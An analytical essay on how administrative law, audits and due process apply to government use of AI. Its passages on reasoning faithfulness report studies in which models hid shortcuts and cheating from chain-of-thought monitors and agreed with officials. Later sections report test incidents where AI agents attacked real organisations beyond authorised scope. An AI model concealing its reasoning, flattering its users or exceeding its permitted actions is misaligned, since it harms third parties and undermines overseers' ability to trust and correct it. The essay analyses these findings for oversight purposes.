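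The Supreme Court strengthened that standard in *Seven County* (2025), at least for environmental studies. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah after writing an environmental study of about 3,600 pages. The appeals court in Washington thought the study should have included more about the extra drilling and refining that the railway would cause. All eight justices who took part disagreed. Five of them wrote that courts must give agencies "substantial deference" on the scope of such a study, and they relied on *Baltimore Gas* for deference to predictions and scientific judgments generally. Caputo sees no contradiction with *Loper Bright* because he thinks both decisions make government simpler for outsiders to follow.

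Together the two cases give agencies a reason to present legal questions as technical ones. Suppose an agency uses a model to classify a ditch, from satellite images, as one of the "waters of the United States", which federal law protects. How often the ditch holds water is a question of fact, and a court would probably accept a well-tested estimate. Whether a ditch that is wet for three months a year counts as a "water" is a question of law, which judges now decide for themselves. A model trained on old classifications will combine both judgments in a single label, and a court can't separate them unless the agency discloses what definition those classifications used.

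### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A language model can explain its answer in clear English, but the explanation may not describe how it reached the answer. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks more promising. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what influenced the answer.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' stated reasoning discloses what influenced their answers by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so faithful reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and a hint in a quiz is a rather artificial influence.

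The more worrying evidence for agencies comes from Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, Google accidentally penalised the model for taking shortcuts in a way that applied to its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fall in open discussion therefore did not mean that the model took fewer shortcuts, and Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise a model's written reasoning. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had deliberately applied such a penalty in an earlier experiment, reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Their model kept cheating at coding tasks but hid its intentions, and they advised developers against putting strong pressure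 of this kind on written reasoning.

An agency could easily make the same mistake. The law bars the EPA from considering cost when it sets limits for pollutants such as soot. If the EPA used a model to set and explain a limit, its lawyers rejected every draft that mentioned cost, and engineers trained the model on those rejections, the model might learn to leave cost out of its explanations while still letting cost influence the limit. The explanations would then look more lawful but reveal less about how the model chose the limit.

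Written reasoning is still useful. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was too hard to complete without writing out the steps. A long calculation of expected deaths is therefore better evidence of how a model reached its answer than a one-line reason for a quick judgment. In the humanities grants case, ChatGPT had to answer yes or no before explaining, so unless it had reasoned privately first, the explanation could not have influenced the answer.

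People don't reliably know the reasons for their decisions either. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. Caputo makes the same point about claims examiners, who may not know why they refused a claim.

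The comparison between people and models is closer than critics of AI sometimes suggest, but each has an advantage. Officials take an oath, and the law protects those who report wrongdoing, as the article in The Regulatory Review points out. Officials also talk to each other and leave emails behind, which is how the truth came out in the census case. A model has no colleagues to talk to, but an auditor can run it on the same file a thousand times, which can't be done with an examiner who remembers the file. If the model's stated reason for refusing a claim is that the applicant could do desk work, the auditor can change the medical evidence on that point and see whether the refusal stands. If changing only the applicant's postcode reverses the result, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

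If a model's explanation misstates how it reached its output, how much that matters legally depends on what the official does with the explanation. When she checks the model's argument against the evidence and adopts it because it convinces her, it becomes her own reason, however the model produced it, just as an argument in a junior colleague's memo would. When she relies on the model's score and attaches its explanation unread, the decision has no real reason if that explanation is false.

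### May a model write the justification?

According to the Yale Journal on Regulation's summary, Bridget Dooling argues that AI-drafted justifications breach the decision-maker's duty to engage in reasoned decision-making. On that view, the Department of Transportation would act unlawfully if it had a model write the explanation for a new rule on train brakes. Dooling has also written elsewhere about "writing as thinking". An official who has to write out the case for a rule may discover that there isn't one. *Chenery* and the census case give her some support, because both require reasons that really are the agency's. But neither case forbids an agency to adopt words that somebody else wrote, if it believes them.

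Jones and Ünel expect most judges to look no further than the published rule, but they think the use of AI could be decisive against an agency whose reasons already look weak. They also worry that models tend to agree with whoever is asking, so an official who hints that she wants cheaper brakes may get an analysis that favours them. They think a model trained on an agency's own data is safer than a public chatbot because staff can check the data. Such checks help with data quality but would not stop the model from agreeing with the official.

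Cary Coglianese, who argued in 2017 that machine learning fits existing doctrine, is more interested in whether AI makes the agency's work worse. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, he warns that a model may produce a matter-of-fact answer to a policy question it isn't capable of answering, and that agencies can't rely on such "bluster". For the brake rule, the department would need a forecast of what the brakes would do, backed by evidence such as stopping distances or accident records, rather than just a confident paragraph predicting fewer accidents.

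Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, would have courts adjust their scrutiny to the circumstances. Judges would look harder in three situations:

- Congress left the agency a lot of room for value choices. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, must reject tobacco products that are not "appropriate for the protection of the public health".
- The AI drafted the rule or produced the analysis, as opposed to finding documents or summarising them.
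- The rule affects people's rights or safety.

The brake rule would get close scrutiny on at least the last two counts. The approach is sensible, but judges can apply it only if they know what the AI did, and agencies don't always disclose that. It is also in tension with current doctrine on the first point, since courts usually give an agency more freedom when Congress has given it a broad power. Orbea and Froude answer that an agency with broad power should use AI with correspondingly greater care.

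Coglianese's question is the most useful one for an agency to ask itself, because a rule based on a sound forecast is better for the public whether a person or an AI wrote the explanation. But answering it doesn't settle how much the department should be willing to spend to prevent one accident. On that question, Dooling's insistence on human reasoning is much harder to dismiss.

### A file and an audit in place of an explanation

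Caputo doubts that better explanations will solve the problem. If courts insist that agencies explain AI outputs in the traditional way, he expects agencies to produce good stories that prove nothing about whether the system works. He proposes that courts look at how the agency tested the system. An agency would keep a Model and System Dossier for any AI system it relies on in making rules or deciding cases, and the file would form part of the administrative record. A file on a model for disability claims might look like this:

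| Part of the file | What it would cover |
|---|---|
| Role | Whether the model recommends or decides, and how often officials reject its output |
| Data | Which past claims it learned from, and what they leave out |
| Performance | Error rates, overall and for different groups of claimants |
| Stress tests | What happened when testers tried to fool it, and which faults remain |
| Monitoring | How staff will notice a loss of accuracy, and what they will do about it |
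| Explanations | What the model can show about a single decision, and how far to trust it |
| Changes | Every version, and the reason for each change |
| Responsibility | Who owns the system and who can approve changes |
| Supplier | The agency's right to audit, and what the supplier keeps secret |

The amount of detail in the record would depend on the stakes, so a program that sorts mail would need only a short record. Where the model's settings involve value choices, such as how many wrongful refusals to tolerate, the agency would also have to explain in the record how it made those choices.

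Under the second part of the proposal, deference to audit, a court would presume that the technical part of a decision was reasonable if the agency had completed the file, tested the system, kept monitoring it and obtained independent confirmation that it met a defined standard. Challengers could rebut the presumption by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed, but not merely by arguing that nobody should trust AI. If a supplier claimed that its tests were trade secrets, the court could let the challengers' experts see them in confidence.

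This would be better than asking the model why it did something, since an error rate is much harder to invent than a rationale. It is less clear how a careful agency would benefit from the presumption. After *Seven County*, judges may well defer on technical matters whether or not anyone has audited the model, so an audit helps an agency only if courts are tougher on agencies that skip it. Caputo wants them to be, but under *Vermont Yankee* judges cannot add procedures of their own, and penalising an agency for lacking an audit comes close to requiring one. Congress would probably have to write the presumption into a statute.

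### Weak audits and captured auditors

The aluminium waste in *Columbia Falls* passed an official test and still leaked too much arsenic. An AI audit can fail in the same way. Suppose auditors check 2,000 disability claims and find 100 wrong decisions, which meets a standard of 95% accuracy. Only ten of the claims involve long COVID, and the model got two of those wrong. The model's error rate for these claimants could be 20%, or the result could be chance. Even with an error rate of 5%, about 9% of samples of ten claims would contain two or more errors.

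A claimant with long COVID would struggle to rebut the presumption with two errors, and she can't rerun the audit herself. If the auditors had deliberately included 200 such claims and found 40 wrong, she would have a very strong case. Caputo's file calls for separate error rates by group and type of case, but a rate from ten claims is nearly useless. The audit standard would need to set a minimum number of claims for each group. A court should also treat bad results from real use as enough to rebut the presumption, however well the system did in testing.

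Somebody also has to audit honestly. Caputo suggests combining three kinds of auditor:

- Units inside each agency, which know the system best but may share the blind spots of the people who built it.
- Outside government bodies, such as inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office (which audits spending for Congress) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models.
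- A central office that reviews the systems with the greatest effects, much as the White House already reviews major regulations.

He accepts that auditors inside an agency may lack independence, so he wants outside bodies to supplement them, and he accepts that those bodies would need more technical staff. His remedies for capture target suppliers. He wants contracts to guarantee audit rights and let agencies change supplier, but these terms do little about pressure from inside the government. Most of the auditors answer to the President, who dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and the central reviewers would work for the White House. An administration that badly wanted to use a system could pressure nearly all of them. The Government Accountability Office is more independent because it belongs to Congress, but for the same reason a statute that made its approval decisive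 might conflict with *Bowsher*. Its reports could still serve as evidence for challengers. Publishing the test cases, with personal details removed, would also let universities and claimants' lawyers repeat an audit that looked too generous.

### Will audits slow everything down?

Caputo complains that each failure in administrative law has produced another layer of procedure, so he has to explain why his file would not be one more. He argues that agencies can reuse an audit across many decisions, and that checking an answer generally takes less work than producing it. The effort spent on oversight could then grow more slowly than the agency's workload. He admits that this could be wrong, and that the proposal fails if the effort of auditing rises in step with the complexity of the systems. He also hopes that future methods for inspecting a model's internal workings will make some procedures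 unnecessary.

The first answer is convincing for benefit claims. A $2 million audit spread over 200,000 claims adds $10 to each, far less than the cost of a single lawsuit over a wrongful refusal. It is weaker for one-off rules. If an agency uses a model once, to estimate deaths from soot, it must pay for the whole audit for that one decision, on top of the comments and the 200-page preamble. It may be better for the agency to publish its assumptions and rerun the model when somebody objects, as the EPA did in *Costle*.

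### What a court can order

When an agency loses, the court can set the decision aside or send it back while leaving it in force. AI makes this choice harder because one fault can affect many cases. Suppose the model above decides 200,000 claims a year, 1,000 of them involving long COVID, and gets 200 of those wrong. If the court set aside all 200,000 decisions, the agency would have to repeat 199,000 that were unrelated to the fault, and claimants could wait months for money they were already receiving. Caputo therefore expects that sending decisions back while leaving them in force will often be better than setting them all aside, except where a system has systematically refused people who qualify. He also suggests orders that target a particular failure and, for agencies with deeper problems, compulsory outside audits.

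In this example the court could order officials to decide the 1,000 claims again and stop using the model for new claims of that type. Correcting the model would then help every later claimant, whereas correcting one examiner on appeal may not change even that examiner's next decision. But the agency can carry out such an order only if it knows which version of the model decided each claim, so the record of changes in the file may matter as much as the error rates.

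The agency could also do what the Commission did after *Chenery* and reach the same result with a better explanation. That is fair if the court objected only to the explanation. But if the court found that the model was wrong about one in five long COVID claims, the agency would have to fix the model or stop using it for those claims.

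## The rights of the person who is bound

A lawsuit over a faulty model may end years after the model denied someone's claim. The claimant needs to know much sooner what the agency must tell her and whether anyone must hear her side. In the United States, these rights start with the Constitution, which forbids the government to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. A benefit that someone already receives under a statute counts as property, so the rule covers a disability pension as well as a house. But it doesn't give everyone harmed by a government decision the right to a hearing.

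### One street and a whole city

Around 1900 Denver paved a street and divided the bill among the owners of the land beside it. The city invited written complaints and promised to hear them before it fixed anyone's share. The owners sent a long protest, arguing among other things that the work was unfinished and that the charges exceeded the benefit to their land. The council met without telling them, recorded that nobody had objected to the division of the bill, and approved that division.

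In *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court voided a charge on property owners for paving a street because the owners had been allowed only to file written objections. The Court held that they also had a right to support their objections "by argument however brief, and, if need be, by proof, however informal". It did not give them a right to a hearing on whether to pave the street.

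A few years later, Colorado's tax boards raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. A company that owned land there complained that it had no chance to be heard, and lost in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had dissented in *Londoner*, wrote that there must be a limit to individual argument "if government is to go on". He reasoned that when a rule applies to more than a few people, they protect themselves through their power over those who make it. He distinguished *Londoner* because it concerned a small number of owners, each affected on individual grounds.

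The distinction also has a practical basis. Every owner faced the same question of whether assessors had undervalued the whole of Denver, so one more owner's testimony would have added little. But the owner of a particular corner lot probably knew better than the council whether the paving had improved it.

The two cases are easy to apply to a simple AI system. An agency makes a general rule when it picks the score at which it will refuse claims, and it makes an individual decision when it applies that score to one claimant. The distinction is harder to draw with a trained model, which applies patterns from a million old claims to several hundred facts about one person. A fault in the patterns may show up only in her result. Citron warned in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated systems combine rulemaking with individual decisions and follow the safeguards of neither. The claimant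 had no chance to comment on the patterns, and the official at her hearing may treat them as settled.

### What a published grid can settle

The disability grid is the best-known example of how the government can fairly combine a general rule with individual decisions. A person qualifies for Social Security disability benefits only if they can do neither their old job nor other work that exists in significant numbers in the national economy. Until 1978, experts testified at each hearing about which jobs were available, and critics complained that the experts treated similar claimants differently. The government then published a table, known as the grid, that showed whether enough jobs existed for each combination of physical ability, age, education and work experience.

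Carmen Campbell, a 52-year-old hotel maid with a bad back, applied for disability benefits in 1979. The judge at her hearing decided she could still do "light work", looked up the matching row in the agency's grid and refused her claim. An appeals court thought the agency should have named particular jobs she could do. In *Heckler, Secretary of Health and Human Services v. Campbell* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. An agency can settle a general fact, such as how many jobs exist, once by rule, but it had to decide what Campbell herself could lift on evidence at a hearing. She could also show that the grid did not describe her accurately, and then the judge was not supposed to apply it.

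That is a good design, but Campbell's hearing shows how it can fail. Light work involves lifting up to 20 pounds. One doctor had written, without explanation, that she could return to "light-duty work". Another put her limit at 10 pounds, which would have entitled her to benefits. Campbell, who had no lawyer, told the judge that her doctor had warned her not to lift weights. He replied that he had noticed her standing up several times. Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall criticised the hearing, and Marshall pointed out that nobody had told her what "light work" meant. The agency later found her disabled from January 1981, on similar evidence.

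A model could work like a much finer grid. *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (Bell 2021) gives the example of a 1960 rule that grounded airline pilots at 60 because of the risk of heart attacks. The rule grounded many healthy pilots, and one that also counted other health factors would have grounded fewer. But Campbell could at least read her row and argue that she belonged in another one. With a model that weighs 400 facts, she might not know which fact to dispute. Bell adds that a model can show that people with certain attributes generally warrant some treatment without showing that any one of them does. He also doubts its value for disputes about past events, such as why an employer punished a union member, where the evidence is what witnesses saw and wrote.

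### What another safeguard is worth

Even a person with a right to be heard may have to wait. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the government had to hold a hearing before it stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits, or could stop them first and hold the hearing later. It told courts to weigh three things:

1. The private interest at stake.
2. The risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much another safeguard would probably reduce it.
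3. The government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Eldridge lost. The majority thought that written medical reports were fairly reliable evidence, that disabled workers were generally less desperate than people on welfare, and that hearings for everyone would be expensive. Brennan wrote in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their house and furniture and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

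Economists and many lawyers read the test as a calculation. Let *p* be the chance of error without the safeguard, *q* the chance with it, *L* the harm from an error and *C* the cost of the safeguard per case. The safeguard is worth adding when (*p* − *q*)*L* exceeds *C*. Suppose that human review of a model's decisions cuts the error rate from 8% to 3%, that each error costs someone $5,000, and that each review costs $120. Each review prevents an expected loss of 5% of $5,000, or $250, so it is worth adding. It would not be if the harm per error fell below $2,400.

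The agency may have a better option that the averages don't show. Suppose that four-fifths of the cases are clear, and that review cuts the error rate in those cases only from 2% to 1.5%. In the remaining fifth, which are difficult, it cuts the rate from 32% to 9%. The overall rates are still 8% and 3%, but a review is worth $25 in a clear case and $1,150 in a difficult one. The agency should review only the difficult cases, if it can tell which they are.

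The error rate is hard to measure. In *Mathews* the parties offered very different reversal rates for the same system. Among people who kept appealing until they got a hearing, 58.6% won. Officials eventually reversed 12.2% of all refusals, or 3.3% excluding the cases they corrected at an early stage. None of these is the error rate, since some people with good claims never appeal and others win with new evidence. An agency that uses a model can get a better estimate by having experienced staff decide a random sample of its cases.

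The formula also implies that people lose protection as AI improves. If the harm and cost stay the same, once a model is wrong in fewer than 2.4% of cases, even a perfect review costs more than the errors it prevents. A government could then cite *Mathews* to justify refusing to let anyone speak to an official.

Many people would find that wrong even if the arithmetic were right. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of the disability system, objected soon after the decision that the test leaves out a person's dignity. Somebody who loses a pension may want to tell an official what happened and hear a reason, even if the answer is still no. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) goes further and argues that vulnerable people should not be induced to give up basic rights because they would be better off according to a utilitarian projection.

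The calculation could include a dollar value for being heard. A review that cuts errors from 2% to 1%, saving $50 at a cost of $120, would then pass only if the hearing itself were worth at least $70 to the claimant. The objection is that nobody should have to show that their hearing is worth $70. The Court left some room for this view. It wrote that cost alone does not control the answer, and that the essence of due process is notice of the case against a person and an "opportunity to meet it". But it also pointed out that money spent on undeserving claimants may come "out of the pockets of the deserving". The best response is probably to keep a cheap minimum for everyone, such as a phone call with someone who has read the file, and use the calculation to decide what to add.

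### Four systems that failed

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits by comparing their claims with tax records. The tax office had only annual incomes, but benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, so the system spread each annual figure evenly over the year. A student might earn A$13,000 from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, then earn nothing and properly claim benefits from January to June. The system would record her as earning A$500 every fortnight, and the government would treat her as owing a debt unless she could prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years before.

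An average is not evidence of what somebody earned in a particular fortnight, so the legal premise was wrong even though the arithmetic was correct. The government conceded this in a test case in November 2019. It had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. It agreed to refund what it had collected, and in 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement that added A$112 million. A royal commission reported in 2023 that officials had received legal advice against averaging before the scheme began. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay the victims a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

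**MiDAS, Michigan.** In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. It too spread people's income over longer periods than they had earned it in, and it treated mismatches with employers' records as possible fraud. It sent questions to people's online benefits accounts, which many had stopped checking because they had gone back to work. If someone didn't answer within ten days, the system could automatically find that they had committed fraud. People found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

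When the state reviewed the results, it found that about 85% of 40,195 fully automatic fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The calculation was faulty, and so was the notice, since people can't answer an accusation they haven't seen. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court held that the victims could sue the state for damages under the state constitution. The state, which had already refunded about $21 million, settled for $20 million later that year.

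Idaho's Medicaid program used a formula to set yearly care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities, and some budgets fell sharply. When recipients asked why, the state at first called the formula a trade secret. According to Richard Eppink, one of the recipients' lawyers, the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records because of errors and built the formula on the rest. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge held that the formula violated due process because its results were arbitrary. He also found that the notices did not explain the cuts properly and that the appeals lacked clear standards for changing a budget. In a settlement approved in 2017, the state agreed to develop a new budget tool.

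Houston's school district scored teachers on how much their pupils' test results had improved, and used the scores in deciding whom to dismiss. A private company calculated the scores with secret software. The district would not correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because rerunning the analysis could change everybody else's. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. Nobody had shown that the calculation was wrong, but a teacher who appealed couldn't prove a mistake or get one corrected. The judge rejected the separate claim that the scores were irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use fairly imprecise methods. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

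A more accurate model might have prevented much of the harm in Idaho and Michigan. It would not have helped in Australia, where the software did what officials wanted, and Houston's teachers would still have been unable to check their scores. Requiring a person to take part would not have been enough either. Michigan's staff-assisted findings were wrong less often than the automatic ones, though the cases may also have differed. Even so, 44% of the staff-assisted findings were wrong, which is far too high an error rate for accusations of fraud.

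### Is there a right to a human decision?

After failures like these, it is natural to demand that a person make the decision. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines four possible grounds for such a right:

- Accuracy across the population.
- The claimant's interest in taking part and giving reasons.
- The state's duty to reason properly and to treat people as individuals.
- Harm to society more broadly.

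He concludes that none of them supports a general right. His argument covers decisions that governments make in large numbers with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare claims and bail, and it excludes many matters that now go to trial. He also thinks human and machine decisions are harder to tell apart than they seem, because people choose the data and design the software. The dispute is therefore mostly about when a human takes part.

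Requiring humans to make decisions can lead to worse results. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, dropped a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents, and then found far fewer defective pipes. He proposes instead a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his argument that there is no reason to prefer human errors unless machine errors are harder to fix.

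Statistical calibration is a weak protection by itself. If 30% of claims are invalid, a system that gives every claim a 30% chance of being invalid is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which claims are invalid. Huq also wants his right to address due process, privacy and discrimination, so he clearly means something more demanding. But any such standard describes how a system treats people in general. A claimant whose employer reported her wages under the wrong name needs somebody to correct her case, even if the system has passed every test.

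Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* warns that individual appeals can make overall accuracy worse. Its example is an algorithm that grades students. Suppose 200 students appeal, 50 whose grades are too low and 150 whose grades are right but whose parents are rich and persistent. If the reviewers correct 40 of the 50 and wrongly raise 60 of the 150, the number of wrong grades rises from 50 to 70. Langford (2020) argues more generally that critics of automation need to weigh the failures of machines against those of people.

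Citron proposes checking the system as well as the individual case. She described how programmers in Colorado had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits software, a problem no single claimant could have discovered. She would partly replace the contest between claimant and agency with an inquisitorial process, in which officials look for faults by testing the software and recording how it reached each result. This also changes the cost-benefit balance under *Mathews*, because an inspection that costs far too much for one claim can pay for itself across all the claims a model decides.

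Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, is also sceptical of relying on courts, because lawsuits are sporadic and focus on individual mistakes. He reports that agencies' internal measures have often done more to improve accuracy and consistency. Robodebt supports part of his argument. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled several times that averaging could not establish a debt. The government did not challenge his rulings but kept using the method on everyone else. However, Robodebt also gives reason to doubt internal measures, since the officials who could have stopped the scheme had legal advice against it.

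Carney's cases also show why people still need individual appeals. He helped the people in front of him because he was free to decide that the government's method was wrong. An appeal does little good if the official hearing it must accept the model's result. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) treats this as a right in itself, and suggests testing a rule by how far it is tailored to the individual, how uncertain its results are and how much harm it could do. Huq himself gives the example of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost her chance of federal housing help because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. She got the mistake corrected only when one conscientious person looked into it.

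People are often bad at overseeing algorithms, as Green found in his survey of oversight policies. Solove and Matsumi (2024) agree, but they also think that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle. So Huq is probably right that a person need not make every first decision, but this doesn't settle what should happen on appeal. An agency could let a model initially approve or refuse claims, and let anyone it refuses appeal to an official who can take new evidence and overrule it. A second AI system might find a misattributed wage record faster than the official, but it would be a poor substitute if it had the same instructions as the first, because an AI system told to average incomes would have upheld the robodebts.

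### The European right to an explanation

People have to know what went wrong to use an appeal. Under the *SCHUFA* ruling, a person in Europe can challenge a credit score as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The General Data Protection Regulation also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on February 27, 2025.

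A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The firm that ran the check cited trade secrecy and would not properly explain the result. The Court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula is not enough. Showing how different data would have changed the result may be enough. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

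This would have helped the Houston teachers, because a judge could have examined the secret software and decided how much of it they were entitled to see. The American ruling instead left the company's secret intact and put pressure on the district to stop using the scores. American law has no equally general right to an explanation. But in *Mathews*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a process without a prior hearing partly because the agency told people its tentative reasons, let their representatives see everything it had relied on, and gave them a chance to respond before it stopped payments. An agency that relies on a secret score does not offer those protections, so it can't simply cite *Mathews* to justify skipping a prior hearing.

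An explanation of how different data would have changed the result is most useful for finding factual mistakes. If the phone company tells a customer that she would have passed with an income of €1,800 a month, and she earns €2,400, she knows that her record is wrong. Such an explanation would have helped the student with the robodebt much less. She would have learned that a lower annual income would have meant no debt, which is true but suggests that she could dispute only her income. The real fault was that the government had spread her earnings evenly over the year. She needed to know this, and she needed someone like Carney who could rule that the law did not allow it.

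## Whether oversight built for agencies suits AI

Reason-giving, public comment and appeals grew up around organisations made of people. The case for applying them to AI rests on Caputo's comparison between agencies and AI systems, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An agency knows more about its subject than the legislature and courts that oversee it, and an advanced AI system may know more than the people who rely on it.
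2. An agency may pursue aims other than those its creators gave it, and so may an AI system.
3. Procedures have kept agencies acceptably accountable, although their overseers never matched their expertise.
4. Similar procedures can therefore keep AI systems acceptably accountable.

The conclusion also depends on AI systems having whatever makes the procedures work on agencies. Most of the serious objections concern that assumption.

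### Experts that nobody can check

An agency usually knows more about its subject than a judge does, but someone outside the agency usually knows as much. In the cement-dust case, a company's engineer recalculated the EPA's test result, and the judges only had to make the agency answer him. If an AI system knew more than both the engineers and the judges, nobody could write a critique like his, except perhaps with the help of another AI system.

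AI has not reached that point in every field. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The models kept improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, but did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The tests concerned AI research, so they are only a rough guide to government work. Still, they suggest AI is strongest where outsiders can most easily check its work, which supports the comparison with agencies.

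### Aims that go wrong in a different way

Good evidence now shows that AI systems sometimes act against their overseers' wishes. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity test in which AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. AISI ran the test 122 times and found 19 such actions in 10 of the runs, according to figures quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. The testers had allowed internet access and turned off some safety filters, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave in a benefits office.

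These models' aims seem to go wrong in a different way from a captured agency's. Anthropic investigated four other incidents, in which its models attacked real systems during security exercises that an outside partner had mistakenly left connected to the internet. It found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the exercise, and in some cases they tried to stop. Their main fault was recklessness about the harm they might do while trying to solve the exercise.

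When an industry captures an agency, lawyers can look for who benefits, as they did with the coal producers in *Carter Coal*. Nobody benefited from these attacks, so conflict-of-interest rules would not have caught them. Overseers would also need to look for harm to people outside the assigned task. Human officials can be reckless in this way too, as Robodebt showed.

### Has procedure worked on agencies?

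Caputo himself doubts that procedure has served agencies well. In his account, judges in the railway age could not tell whether a freight rate was right, so they checked whether the agency had gathered enough evidence and followed a fair process. The Administrative Procedure Act extended this approach across the government in 1946. The environmental laws of the 1960s and 1970s then brought longer records and closer scrutiny of agencies' reasoning. Each period added duties without removing the old ones. Caputo calls the result a "scrutability tax" on the public, in the form of delay, expense and documents that agencies write mainly to protect themselves in court.

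The tax also protects some people more than others. Caputo borrows a distinction from the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, who compared continuous oversight to a police patrol and oversight that waits for complaints to a fire alarm. Congress relies heavily on complaints, and the groups best placed to make them are those that can afford to follow an agency all year. A construction company that will sue over a pollution rule gets attention that children with asthma do not. Even if a campaign sends a million form letters, the agency's lawyers will concentrate on the few technical submissions that look like the start of a lawsuit.

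People who have learned to use existing procedures also resist simpler ones. Caputo thinks this helps explain why the internet changed government so little. An agency that wanted to redesign its work had to change processes set out in regulations, and someone was usually ready to sue to keep them.

Caputo's evidence is historical, and he does not measure how much better or faster decisions would be with less procedure. Some of the delay is useful, since the engineer's correction in the cement case also took time. But the history supports a weaker claim than the comparison needs. Procedure has kept agencies mostly within the law and exposed some bad reasons, but it has done less to make their decisions correct. Anyone who copies it for AI should expect similar results, including procedure that accumulates over time.

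### What people add to the procedures

Procedures also work much better because people run agencies, and an official who invents evidence can lose her job or go to prison. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court defended presidential control partly by arguing that when officials use power badly, the public should know whom to blame "and whom to fire". Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but warned that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing".

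An agency can stop using a model, but that prospect does not deter the model from misconduct as the threat of dismissal deters an official. Suppose auditors catch 1% of the officials who take a bribe, and each loses $500,000 in future pay and pension. Taking a bribe then has an expected cost of $5,000, which should deter most officials from accepting one of $1,000. A model has no pay or pension to lose. Its developers can retrain it, but only to remove faults that somebody has found. Any penalty meant to deter must therefore fall on people or organizations, such as the official who adopted the model or the company that sold it.

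Officials also argue, resign and talk to reporters. Much of what the public knows about the Department of Transportation's plan to draft rules with Gemini came from its employees, and officials' emails helped expose the real history of the census question. If an agency replaced those employees with software, it would still have a duty to give its true reasons, but fewer witnesses could contradict it.

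Finally, judges and officials share much common sense, so the law can leave many things unsaid. Current models usually understand what people mean, but they can fail in odd ways. In one of the incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, because the company had the same name as the exercise's fictional target and the model could reach it from the exercise's network. A human tester would very probably have stopped to ask. The model did respond to reasons, though, and went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

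Instructions can also become less effective as a model keeps working. After a reminder to stay within its assigned task, Mythos 5 stopped immediately 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. An agency that puts the statute's limits at the top of a long case file may need to repeat them.

### One error in every case

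If a model applies a rule wrongly, it may harm everyone the rule covers, whereas an examiner who misunderstands the rule harms only her own claimants. An appeal to the same model is unlikely to help.

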